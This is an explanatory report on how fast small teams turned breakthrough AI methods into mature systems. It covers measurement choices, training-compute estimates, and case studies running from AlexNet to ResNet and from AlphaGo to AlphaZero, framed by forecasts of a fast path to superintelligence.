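# How fast small teams have matured breakthrough AI paradigms after the first working demonstration

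## What is being measured, and why does it matter for forecasts?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced through a series of paradigms, which are families of systems that share one core learning method. Examples include the deep convolutional networks that took over image recognition in the 2010s and the transformer language models behind today's chatbots. A successful paradigm's maturation time is the calendar time from its first working demonstration to its mature system. The first working demonstration is the earliest public result in which the method does something its rivals cannot, and the mature system is the version treated as the endpoint of the paradigm's history. In several well-known cases, maturation took only two or three years, and the papers along the way often had only a few authors.

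Forecasters have a practical reason to ask how much time, labour and computing power it takes to turn a first success into a mature system. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that a paradigm nobody has yet discovered will lead to superintelligence, AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every domain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he guessed that getting from the point where this paradigm still looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research (a person-year is one person working full time for a year) and at most about two calendar years. He contrasts his guess with *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI's near future, which by his reading puts the same stretch at millions of person-years.

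Byrnes's upper figures of fifteen people and two years describe a very small company doing 30 person-years of work. If he is right, safety tests would have to be ready while the paradigm still looked like a curiosity. Past cases cannot settle whether he is right, because none ended in superintelligence, but they do show how quickly small groups have taken a method from first success to dominance, and what resources they had.

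### Neural networks, training and compute

The systems in question are neural networks or have neural networks at their core. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of the brain. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In an image network, the first layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. An algorithm sets the weights during training, adjusting them to reduce the network's mistakes on a large set of examples. The original transformer of 2017 had 213 million adjustable numbers of this kind, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion.

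Training therefore consists of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Most of it runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that do many calculations at once. Google makes its own chip for training, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which means operations per second and measures the speed of hardware.

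Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, describes two main methods. One uses hardware data, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually reached, typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. For example, ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 GPU-days to train on chips with a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30 percent of that speed, its training compute was about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

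The other method counts operations directly. The 2017 transformer needs about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process one token, a word or piece of a word. Learning from the token takes three times as many, because training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and uses about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass that produces an answer. The developers ran 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

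Researchers compare figures like these in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is three million times the figure for the 2017 transformer, or about six and a half orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence range is a factor of three either way for its firmest estimates, and a factor of about thirty where it has had to guess at the hardware and the training time. Errors of that size could account for a fivefold difference between two systems, but not for a gap of six orders of magnitude.

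Training compute also leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. It puts the computing cost of the whole project, including trial and error, at about $49 million, so a team that could afford only the final run could not have developed the model.

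### The four quantities

Four quantities describe how fast a paradigm matured and what it took.

- The start date is the date of the first working demonstration, as given by its public announcement or paper.
- The end date is the date of the mature system. Which system counts as mature is a judgement, so the date means little unless the system's name stands beside it.
- Staff is the number of people who did the work, converted into person-years where the records allow. The usual evidence is the list of authors on a paper, which is a rough guide at best.
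- Training compute is the number of FLOP that went into training the systems at the start and the end.

Staff and calendar time need separate entries, because 30 person-years can mean fifteen people for two years or 300 people for five weeks. A small staff can also be part of a large effort, because money can substitute for skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that a developer with about $2 million to spend on computing would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories to reproduce GPT-3. With about $10 million, which leaves room for mistakes and inefficient training, about four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have done it.

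### Where the clock starts and stops

A hypothetical project shows how much the answer depends on the choice of dates. Suppose that in March 2010 a hospital researcher has an idea for a program that reads X-rays, and she starts working on it alone. In January 2013 her prototype beats every rival on the hospital's own images, and two colleagues join her. They publish in October 2013, and the team grows to six. In October 2015 their system wins the field's main benchmark, a standard test for comparing programs. A company with forty staff then turns it into a product, and by April 2019 most hospitals use it.

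| Clock starts | Clock stops at the benchmark win (October 2015) | Clock stops at wide use (April 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| First idea (March 2010) | 5 years 7 months, 17 person-years | 9 years 1 month, 157 person-years |
| First internal result (January 2013) | 2 years 9 months, 14 person-years | 6 years 3 months, 154 person-years |
| First publication (October 2013) | 2 years, 12 person-years | 5 years 6 months, 152 person-years |

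Someone who believes in fast progress can accurately cite two years and 12 person-years, while a sceptic can accurately cite nine years and 157 person-years. The choice of end date affects the labour figure most, because a lone inventor adds few person-years and a product team adds many.

Historians of other technologies face the same difficulty. In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2016) measured how long sixteen technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones, spent in their early phase before mass-market growth. They considered three markers for the start of this phase: the first prototype, the first commercial application, and the first commercial product that led to a continuing series. They considered five for the end, including the year of the steepest fall in cost and the year when 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the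 technology. The phase lasted an average of 22 years when measured from the first continuing series to 2.5 percent adoption, and 75 years when measured from the earliest start marker to the latest end marker.

The choice of markers can even change which technology looks faster. By Bento and Wilson's preferred markers, wind power took 15 years and cars took 23, but by the widest markers wind power took 115 years and cars 82. Wind power's figure grows so much because inventors first put it to use in the 1890s, while continuous commercial production in Denmark, the market under study, began almost a century later. Bento and Wilson therefore applied one pair of markers to every technology, chosen because it fitted the theory, had data behind it and agreed well with the alternatives. Comparisons between AI paradigms also need to use the same markers throughout. Two of the end markers depend on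 a technology's eventual peak, so they can be identified only afterwards. AI comparisons have the same limitation, because people in the middle of a fast-moving paradigm know when it began but cannot yet tell which system will count as the mature one.

Language models are a real example. The time from the transformer paper in 2017 to GPT-3 in 2020 is three years. Byrnes counts five years to illustrate how fast AI can move, starting in 2018, before which he says large language models did not exist, and ending with GPT-4 in 2023. Someone interested in use would pick late 2022 as the endpoint, more than two years after GPT-3 appeared. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) explains why. To use GPT-3, people had to apply for access, set up billing and write their own code. It had no chat window, and because OpenAI had not yet trained it to follow instructions, it merely continued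 whatever text it received. It also often rambled or made things up. Although GPT-3 was a research landmark in 2020, it was hardly a usable tool for most scientists.

Publication dates also introduce error because laboratories sometimes delay publishing their results. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind could have published the paper on its comparable model, Gopher, nine months earlier. If a developer delays the first and last papers in a case equally, the measured maturation time is still correct. But if developers become more secretive as a method proves useful, they delay the later paper more, and the measured maturation time is too long.

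Byrnes measures from when the new paradigm first does something "impressive and proto-AGI-ish" to superintelligence, an interval that matches none of these conventions exactly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Helping with AI research, opening up huge commercial opportunities or just being visibly intelligent would qualify as a start, but winning a few benchmarks would not. Byrnes points to probabilistic programming, which beats some benchmarks and has some niche uses while most of the field ignores it. A method in that position may have had its first working demonstration years before Byrnes would start counting, so historical maturation times are probably too long to compare directly with his two years. His endpoint creates the opposite bias, because superintelligence is far beyond any mature system so far. His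 lower figure of zero covers the possibility that a single training run passes both his starting point and superintelligence, perhaps within the same week, and it has no counterpart in a history of published systems.

### Maturing, copying and deploying

Maturing a method means improving it until it reaches its strong form. Copying means reproducing what someone else has shown to work, and deploying means releasing a system to users. People arguing about the speed of AI often use evidence about one of these to support a claim about another.

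The cost of copying a model is a poor guide to the cost of developing the original, as GPT-3 shows. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, though it had not set out to replicate GPT-3. The first successful deliberate replica, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. Rethink Priorities estimated that OPT-175B had a core team of 11 people, against GPT-3's 25, and that its final training run cost $1.7 million, against $12 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, and public know-how and free software also made the job easier. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but were held back mainly because they did not realise how useful it would be. OpenAI's publication removed that obstacle. A forecaster who took Meta's 11 people as the staff needed to mature the method would therefore set the figure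 too low.

Estimates of the current lag between leaders and followers depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. These figures show how long a leader keeps its advantage before others catch up through a mix of copying and original research. They do not show how long the leader took to gain that advantage.

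Deployment follows a separate timetable from invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its innovation into products and its diffusion among users. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates this with legal work: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Computing power is not usually the bottleneck in deployment. Rethink Priorities estimated that even the largest practical deployment of a model like GPT-3 would need about a fifth of the computing budget of development, with a plausible range of 10 to 68 percent.

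Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against a forecast like Byrnes's, because he expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have deployed the new paradigm at all, perhaps even inside their own organisation. Fast maturation is equally weak evidence that offices and hospitals will change quickly. However, the activities affect one another. Developers can use a deployed system to speed up their own research. Deployment also brings in revenue and investors, so a paradigm that needs expensive hardware may be unable to mature without paying users. Byrnes's expectation depends on his view that the next paradigm will need very little computing power, in which case its developers would not depend on that income.

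## How did image recognition get from AlexNet to ResNet in about three years?

Image recognition is the earliest of the fast cases. Its first working demonstration was AlexNet, a deep convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. ResNet, which won in 2015, counts here as the mature system. In those three years, the winning error rate fell from 16.4 percent to 3.6 percent. Convolutional networks date back to the 1980s, so measuring from their invention would give a much longer time.

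### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers were paid to sort into about 22,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest based on it, which began in 2010. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then ran it on test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. Many categories were hard to tell apart, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

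The program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among the five. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 percent. The 2010 winner, a team of twelve led by NEC Labs America, reached 28.2 percent, and two researchers from Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Both teams trained a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed features that described the edges and textures in an image.

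The organisers changed some of the categories in the first two years, but the data stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so error rates from 2012 onwards are directly comparable.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, three researchers at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet, which learned its own features from raw pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network had 60 million weights in eight layers and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. The team's entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

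The 15.3 percent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Five networks trained only on the contest's own data got 16.4 percent, and a single network got 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily. The "two cards for under a week" figure therefore covers training only one network, and the winning entry took several times as much computing.

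Four ingredients accounted for much of the progress, and the first was convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, such as an 11-by-11 grid of weights, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, the network needs far fewer weights than if every unit had its own connection to every pixel. It can also recognise a pattern it learned in one corner of an image when that pattern appears in another. AlexNet had five such layers, each with no more than about 1 percent of the network's weights, but removing any one of them made the results worse.

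Rectified linear units made training faster. Older networks passed each unit's input through an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat for large inputs. Training adjusts a weight according to how much the error changes when the weight changes, so a unit's weights change very slowly when its input falls on the flat part. A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, x), which never flattens for positive inputs. In a small test network, this change cut the training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six.

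A network with 60 million weights can memorise the peculiarities of 1.2 million photographs instead of learning what each kind of object generally looks like. To counter this, the team used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half during training, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph to limit memorisation.

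The last ingredient was a very fast GPU program for convolution, which Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote and made public. Each of their two GPUs had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the units on each and let the GPUs exchange data only at certain layers. They expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would bring further gains.

### Two years of refinement

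In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 percent on the same data. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, got 13.6 percent. Clarifai, a start-up whose entry lists Matthew Zeiler as its only contributor, won with 11.7 percent. Zeiler had worked with Rob Fergus at New York University on a way of visualising what each layer responds to, and used it to choose better layer designs.

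The two best entries of 2014 both used deeper networks. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), from Oxford, kept the design simple and tested the effect of depth alone. Its networks, called VGG after the research group, used 3-by-3 filters throughout. Three such layers in a row cover the same patch of the image as one layer of 7-by-7 filters but need fewer weights, 27C² instead of 49C², where C is the number of channels (filter outputs at each position) going in and out. Going from 11 layers to 16 or 19 lowered the error, but the gain levelled off at 19. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs donated by Nvidia. The team came second with an error of 7.3 percent, and reached 6.8 percent shortly after the contest by combining just two networks.

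The winner, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers and an error of 6.7 percent. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) had nine authors, seven at Google and one each at the universities of North Carolina and Michigan. Their network applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results. Large filters need much more computation than 1-by-1 filters, so the network first uses 1-by-1 filters to combine the channels at each position into fewer channels. As a result, GoogLeNet had a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues attributed most of the field's recent progress to new ideas and better designs, and less to hardware or data, which differs from what AlexNet's developers had expected.

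### Batch normalisation and the human benchmark

In February 2015 two groups got below 5 percent error on ImageNet outside the contest. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training so that each layer receives inputs in a steady range. Without it, every change to the early layers shifts the later layers' inputs. In *Batch Normalization* (2015) they matched the accuracy of the best existing ImageNet network in 7 percent of the training steps, and combining several such networks brought the error down to 4.82 percent. Four researchers at Microsoft reached 4.94 percent with an improved rectified linear unit and a better way of setting the initial weights.

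Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94 percent and presented it as the first published result to surpass human performance on the task. Russakovsky and colleagues got the human figure of 5.1 percent from one annotator, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0 percent. A sample of 1,500 leaves a margin of about one percentage point either way, so 4.94 and 5.1 percent are practically tied.

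The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the annotator's mistakes involved closely related categories such as dog breeds, and about a quarter came from forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, photo filters, drawings and toys. The Microsoft team wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. ResNet is sometimes credited with passing the human figure first, as in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), but these two results came about ten months earlier.

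### ResNet and the problem of depth

Deeper networks had done better every year, but in December 2015 the same four Microsoft researchers showed that adding layers had stopped helping. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared 18-layer and 34-layer "plain" networks, which simply stack layers. The 34-layer network got 28.5 percent of its first guesses wrong, against 27.9 percent for the 18-layer one. It also had the higher error on its own training images, which rules out memorisation as the cause, because a network that memorises does well on the images it has seen and badly on new ones.

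This result is odd because a deeper network can always do at least as well as a shallower one, by copying the shallow network's layers and having each extra layer pass its input through unchanged. Good weights therefore exist, but the training algorithm fails to find them. Kaiming He and colleagues had used batch normalisation and checked that the training signal did not fade on its way back through the layers, which ruled out one familiar explanation. They left the underlying cause open.

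Their remedy was to make "pass the input through unchanged" the easy option. Suppose a block of two or three layers should ideally turn its input x into some output H(x). In a plain network the layers have to learn H(x) from scratch. In a residual network a shortcut carries x around the layers and adds it back at the end, so the block computes

y = F(x) + x

and the layers only have to learn F(x) = H(x) − x, the difference between the desired output and the input. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training just has to push its weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers of filters and rectifiers to reproduce their input exactly. If the best thing is a small adjustment, the layers learn only the adjustment. Measurements supported this account, since the layers in residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than those in plain ones.

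The shortcut adds no weights and almost no arithmetic, so networks with and without it can be compared fairly. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's first-guess error fell to 25.0 percent, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9 percent. A 152-layer network did better still, and a combination of six networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 percent. Extra depth eventually stopped helping. On a smaller dataset, a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than a 110-layer network, probably because it was memorising the training images.

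| Date | System | Named contributors | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 3, University of Toronto | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 1, Clarifai | 11.7% (11.2% with extra data) |
| 2014 | VGG | 2, University of Oxford | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 9, mostly Google | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Improved rectifiers | 4, Microsoft | 4.94% |
| February 2015 | Batch normalisation | 2, Google | 4.82% |
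| December 2015 | ResNet | 4, Microsoft | 3.57% |

These scores somewhat overstate how much the networks themselves improved, because teams also learned to get more accurate results by averaging more predictions per image. GoogLeNet's 6.7 percent error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each image, which took 1,008 times as much computation as running one network on one crop. One network on one crop had an error of 10.1 percent. With one network and ten crops per image, the error on the contest's validation images was 18.2 percent for AlexNet, 9.2 percent for GoogLeNet and 5.7 percent for the 152-layer ResNet. By this measure, the error fell by a factor of about 3, compared with 4.6 in the contest scores.

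Training compute rose too. Based on its layer sizes, AlexNet needed about 0.7 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, and it processed about 108 million images in training, counting repeats. Counting two FLOP per operation and tripling the total to account for learning gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The same calculation for the 152-layer ResNet gives at most about 1 × 10¹⁹, or twenty times as much. So the improvement came from more compute as well as new ideas, although ResNet needed less arithmetic per image than the less accurate 19-layer VGG network.

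The choice of ResNet as the endpoint matters less here than in most cases. By 2017, the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition had fallen to 2.25 percent and the organisers had retired the classification task. Using 2017 as the endpoint would add two years to the timeline and lower the final error rate by a little over one percentage point.

### Small teams in an open field

Twenty different people worked on the systems in the table, counting Szegedy and the four Microsoft researchers once each. If all twenty had worked on nothing else for three years, the total would be 60 person-years, and the true figure is surely lower. But a different team won the contest each year, and each winner built on what its rivals had published, so no single team took the method from AlexNet to ResNet.

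VGG's software was modified from Caffe, a free program by Yangqing Jia, who entered the 2013 contest for Berkeley and was on the GoogLeNet team a year later. GoogLeNet took its 1-by-1 filters from the 2013 runners-up, a team at the National University of Singapore. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best VGG networks publicly. Kaiming He and colleagues based their plain networks on VGG's design and added Google's batch normalisation, then less than a year old. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber published a shortcut similar to ResNet's in the same year, with adjustable gates that could close it, so ResNet's central idea might have appeared soon even without Microsoft.

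This case is therefore good evidence that a handful of people can make a decisive improvement, but weaker evidence that a handful could make all of them. A small company working in secret could have used everything published before it started, but it would have had to find the later steps itself, without other teams (36 in 2014) trying alternatives in parallel. It would also have needed the data, which had taken a large labelling effort before AlexNet.

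### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Researchers kept finding ways to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less training compute long after they had surpassed it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2019 that amount fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, the usual rate of improvement in chips would have made computing about 11 times cheaper.

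Most of that reduction in compute came after ResNet. In 2014, GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. The next improvement among the networks Hernandez and Brown tested was MobileNet in 2017, at 11 times less than AlexNet. VGG needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any given accuracy. During the three fast years, researchers cut the error rate faster than they cut the compute needed for a fixed result. Hernandez and Brown attribute the reduction in compute to batch normalisation, residual shortcuts, sparser connections, better-chosen network sizes and automated searches for good designs, though they did not separate the contributions rigorously.

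The factor of 44 depends on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Like other training-compute figures, the factor leaves out the resources used in development. It also leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over older methods, which might have needed vastly more computing to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown think this last omission is the largest, and that their figure probably understates the progress in algorithms.

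## How did Go programs get from AlphaGo to AlphaZero in about two years?

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, did almost all the work in computer Go, whereas in image recognition the lead passed from team to team. In January 2016 it published AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo counts here as the first working demonstration. AlphaZero, published in December 2017, counts as the mature system because it reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) starting with only the rules. Maturation took just over 22 months, or 26 counting from AlphaGo's winning match, which DeepMind kept secret until it published.

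### Decades of amateur play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game in chess, so no program can examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Programmers had worked on Go since the 1960s, and their biggest advance before AlphaGo was Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006. To judge a position, a program using this method plays many quick, partly random games from there to the end, counts the wins, and tries the moves that have done well more often in later games.

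*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared AlphaGo with older programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. GnuGo, whose methods predated Monte Carlo tree search, was rated 431. Crazy Stone, the best commercial program of 2015, was rated 1,929, the level of a strong amateur. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 on many machines. Nine years of work on tree search had gained about 1,500 points, and AlphaGo added nearly 1,000 more on one machine.

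An early sign came in the winter of 2014–15, when DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently trained deep convolutional networks to predict expert moves, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, was one of the DeepMind paper's four authors. The networks picked moves without looking ahead and were still weak players. DeepMind's won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a free program that used tree search, and Edinburgh's won 12 percent against a similar program, Fuego. Because they lost to existing programs, these networks were not yet a working demonstration, though counting from them gives a maturation time of three years.

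| Date | System | Result | Elo | Authors on paper | Hardware used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 | 20 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 | No separate paper | 48 TPUs |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | No separate paper | 4 TPUs |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 | 17 | 4 TPUs |
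| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Superhuman at Go, chess and shogi | Not comparable | 13 | 4 TPUs |

Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles. In May 2017 a version of AlphaGo Master also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. DeepMind's MuZero, published in November 2019, learned its own model of each game and no longer needed the rules for its search. Using MuZero as the endpoint would make the maturation time almost four years, but no human player had been a match for these programs since early 2017.

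### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go program can reduce its search by considering fewer moves at each turn, or by evaluating a position without playing it out to the end. AlphaGo had a separate neural network for each purpose.

The policy network took a board position and gave every legal move a probability. It first learned from 28 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an online server. After this training, it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier network. A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Without any search, this copy won 85 percent of its games against the Go program Pachi.

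The value network estimated who would win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

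During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks with tree search by running thousands of simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its search tree, each time taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result in earlier simulations. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steers the search towards moves that look promising and that it has seldom tried.
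2. When the program reaches a position it has not yet explored, it adds the position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a P for each move from there.
3. The program evaluates this position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a much simpler and faster policy plays the game to its end, giving a result z of +1 or −1. The evaluation is the average, (v + z) / 2.
4. The program updates Q and N for every move along the path.

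After searching, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. On a single machine, removing the value network lowered its rating from 2,890 to 2,416, and removing the fast playouts instead lowered it to 2,177. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517, well below Crazy Stone. DeepMind's achievement was therefore to make the parts work together, since tree search was nine years old and others had already published work on move prediction.

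### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Lee kept this design, with larger networks and one important change: its value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played using its full search. The team repeated this cycle of play and training several times. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was trained entirely by such a cycle. It used a single network that takes a position and outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. The network began with random weights and learned by self-play, generating its own training data by playing against itself.

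For each move in a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move received gave a new set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than the network's own first guess p. When the game ended, the program recorded the winner as z. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The third penalises large weights to discourage memorisation, with c set at 0.0001. Minimising this loss trains the network to predict immediately what previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next round of search starts from better predictions and finds still better moves.

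Search also provides a target for every move, even in games the program loses. Learning only from wins and losses gives much less information, because a single result covers a hundred or more moves. However, search improves on the network's guesses only if the value estimates are reasonably accurate. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the system in 2026, explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that bad estimates at the ends of the search tree spread back through it and can lead the search to choose worse moves than the network would on its own.

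AlphaGo Zero removed several parts of the earlier design:

- It did without human games, and so without the limit that human play might set on what the program could learn.
- It replaced 48 layers of input, which included hand-designed features such as how many empty points surround a group of stones, with 17 layers showing only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was.
- It dropped the fast playouts, along with the separate policy that had produced them, and relied on v alone.
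- It merged the policy and value networks into one.

Other changes probably added more strength than dropping the human games, which attracted the most attention. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm, search and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and the playouts. Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 above Master. Silver and colleagues also tested the network design separately by training four networks on the same games. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 points, and using residual blocks added over 600 more. DeepMind took this shortcut design from ResNet, an image-recognition network that another company had developed and published.

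A network trained on human moves was stronger at first than a self-taught network of the same design, and it remained better at predicting what professionals would play. The self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

AlphaZero simplified the method further. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that one algorithm reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of starting from random play. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its data by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not change a Go position's value. AlphaZero dropped this step because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. It also updated a single network continually, instead of testing each new network against the previous best before using it.

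### Fewer parts, far more computing

The original AlphaGo trained on 50 GPUs for about four weeks: three weeks to predict human moves, one day to improve the policy network through self-play, and one week to train the value network. This took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated from the layer sizes and the number of training positions.

AlphaGo Zero used the single four-TPU machine often associated with it to play a match. In its first training run, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. If games averaged 200 moves and self-play also ran on four-TPU machines, the run needed about 1,500 machines, or 6,000 TPUs. AlphaZero's developers used a similar number, 5,000, to generate its games.

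Playing the games took almost all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, and learning from them added less than 1 percent. One evaluation by its network takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so 1,600 evaluations per move over 4.9 million games comes to about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, which implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By these rough estimates, the first run used about 250 times as much training compute as the original AlphaGo, and the second about 3,000 times as much. Between AlexNet and ResNet, training compute rose only about twentyfold. DeepMind had replaced human knowledge with an amount of computing that few organisations other than Google could have supplied in 2017.

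The team was small by comparison. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and the AlphaGo Zero paper has 17. Ten people are on both, for a total of 27. If all 27 had worked on nothing else for the two years between the Fan Hui match and AlphaGo Zero, the total would be 54 person-years. According to the contribution statement, a core group of nine designed and built AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and search. Seven worked on the algorithm and four on the search, including two who did both. Fan Hui joined the project after losing to AlphaGo and helped evaluate AlphaGo Zero. These figures exclude the engineers who designed Google's chips and ran its data centres, as well as the work before October 2015.

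### Passing through the human range

Judging by its matches, AlphaGo rose from the lower professional ranks to the top in five months. In October 2015, it lost two of five fast, informal games to Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to 9 dan. The version that beat Lee Sedol the following March was rated about 600 points higher. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that a win over a professional had been thought at least a decade away.

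AlphaGo Zero's three-day run went through the same range much faster. After three hours it played like a beginner who cares only about capturing stones, and after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. It also learned in a different order from humans, understanding ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to use this run to measure how ability generally grows with computing power. He read the published curve as showing a rise from about 2,400 Elo at hour 15 to about 4,000 at hour 40. He took 2,400 to be roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player and 4,000 to be somewhat above the best.

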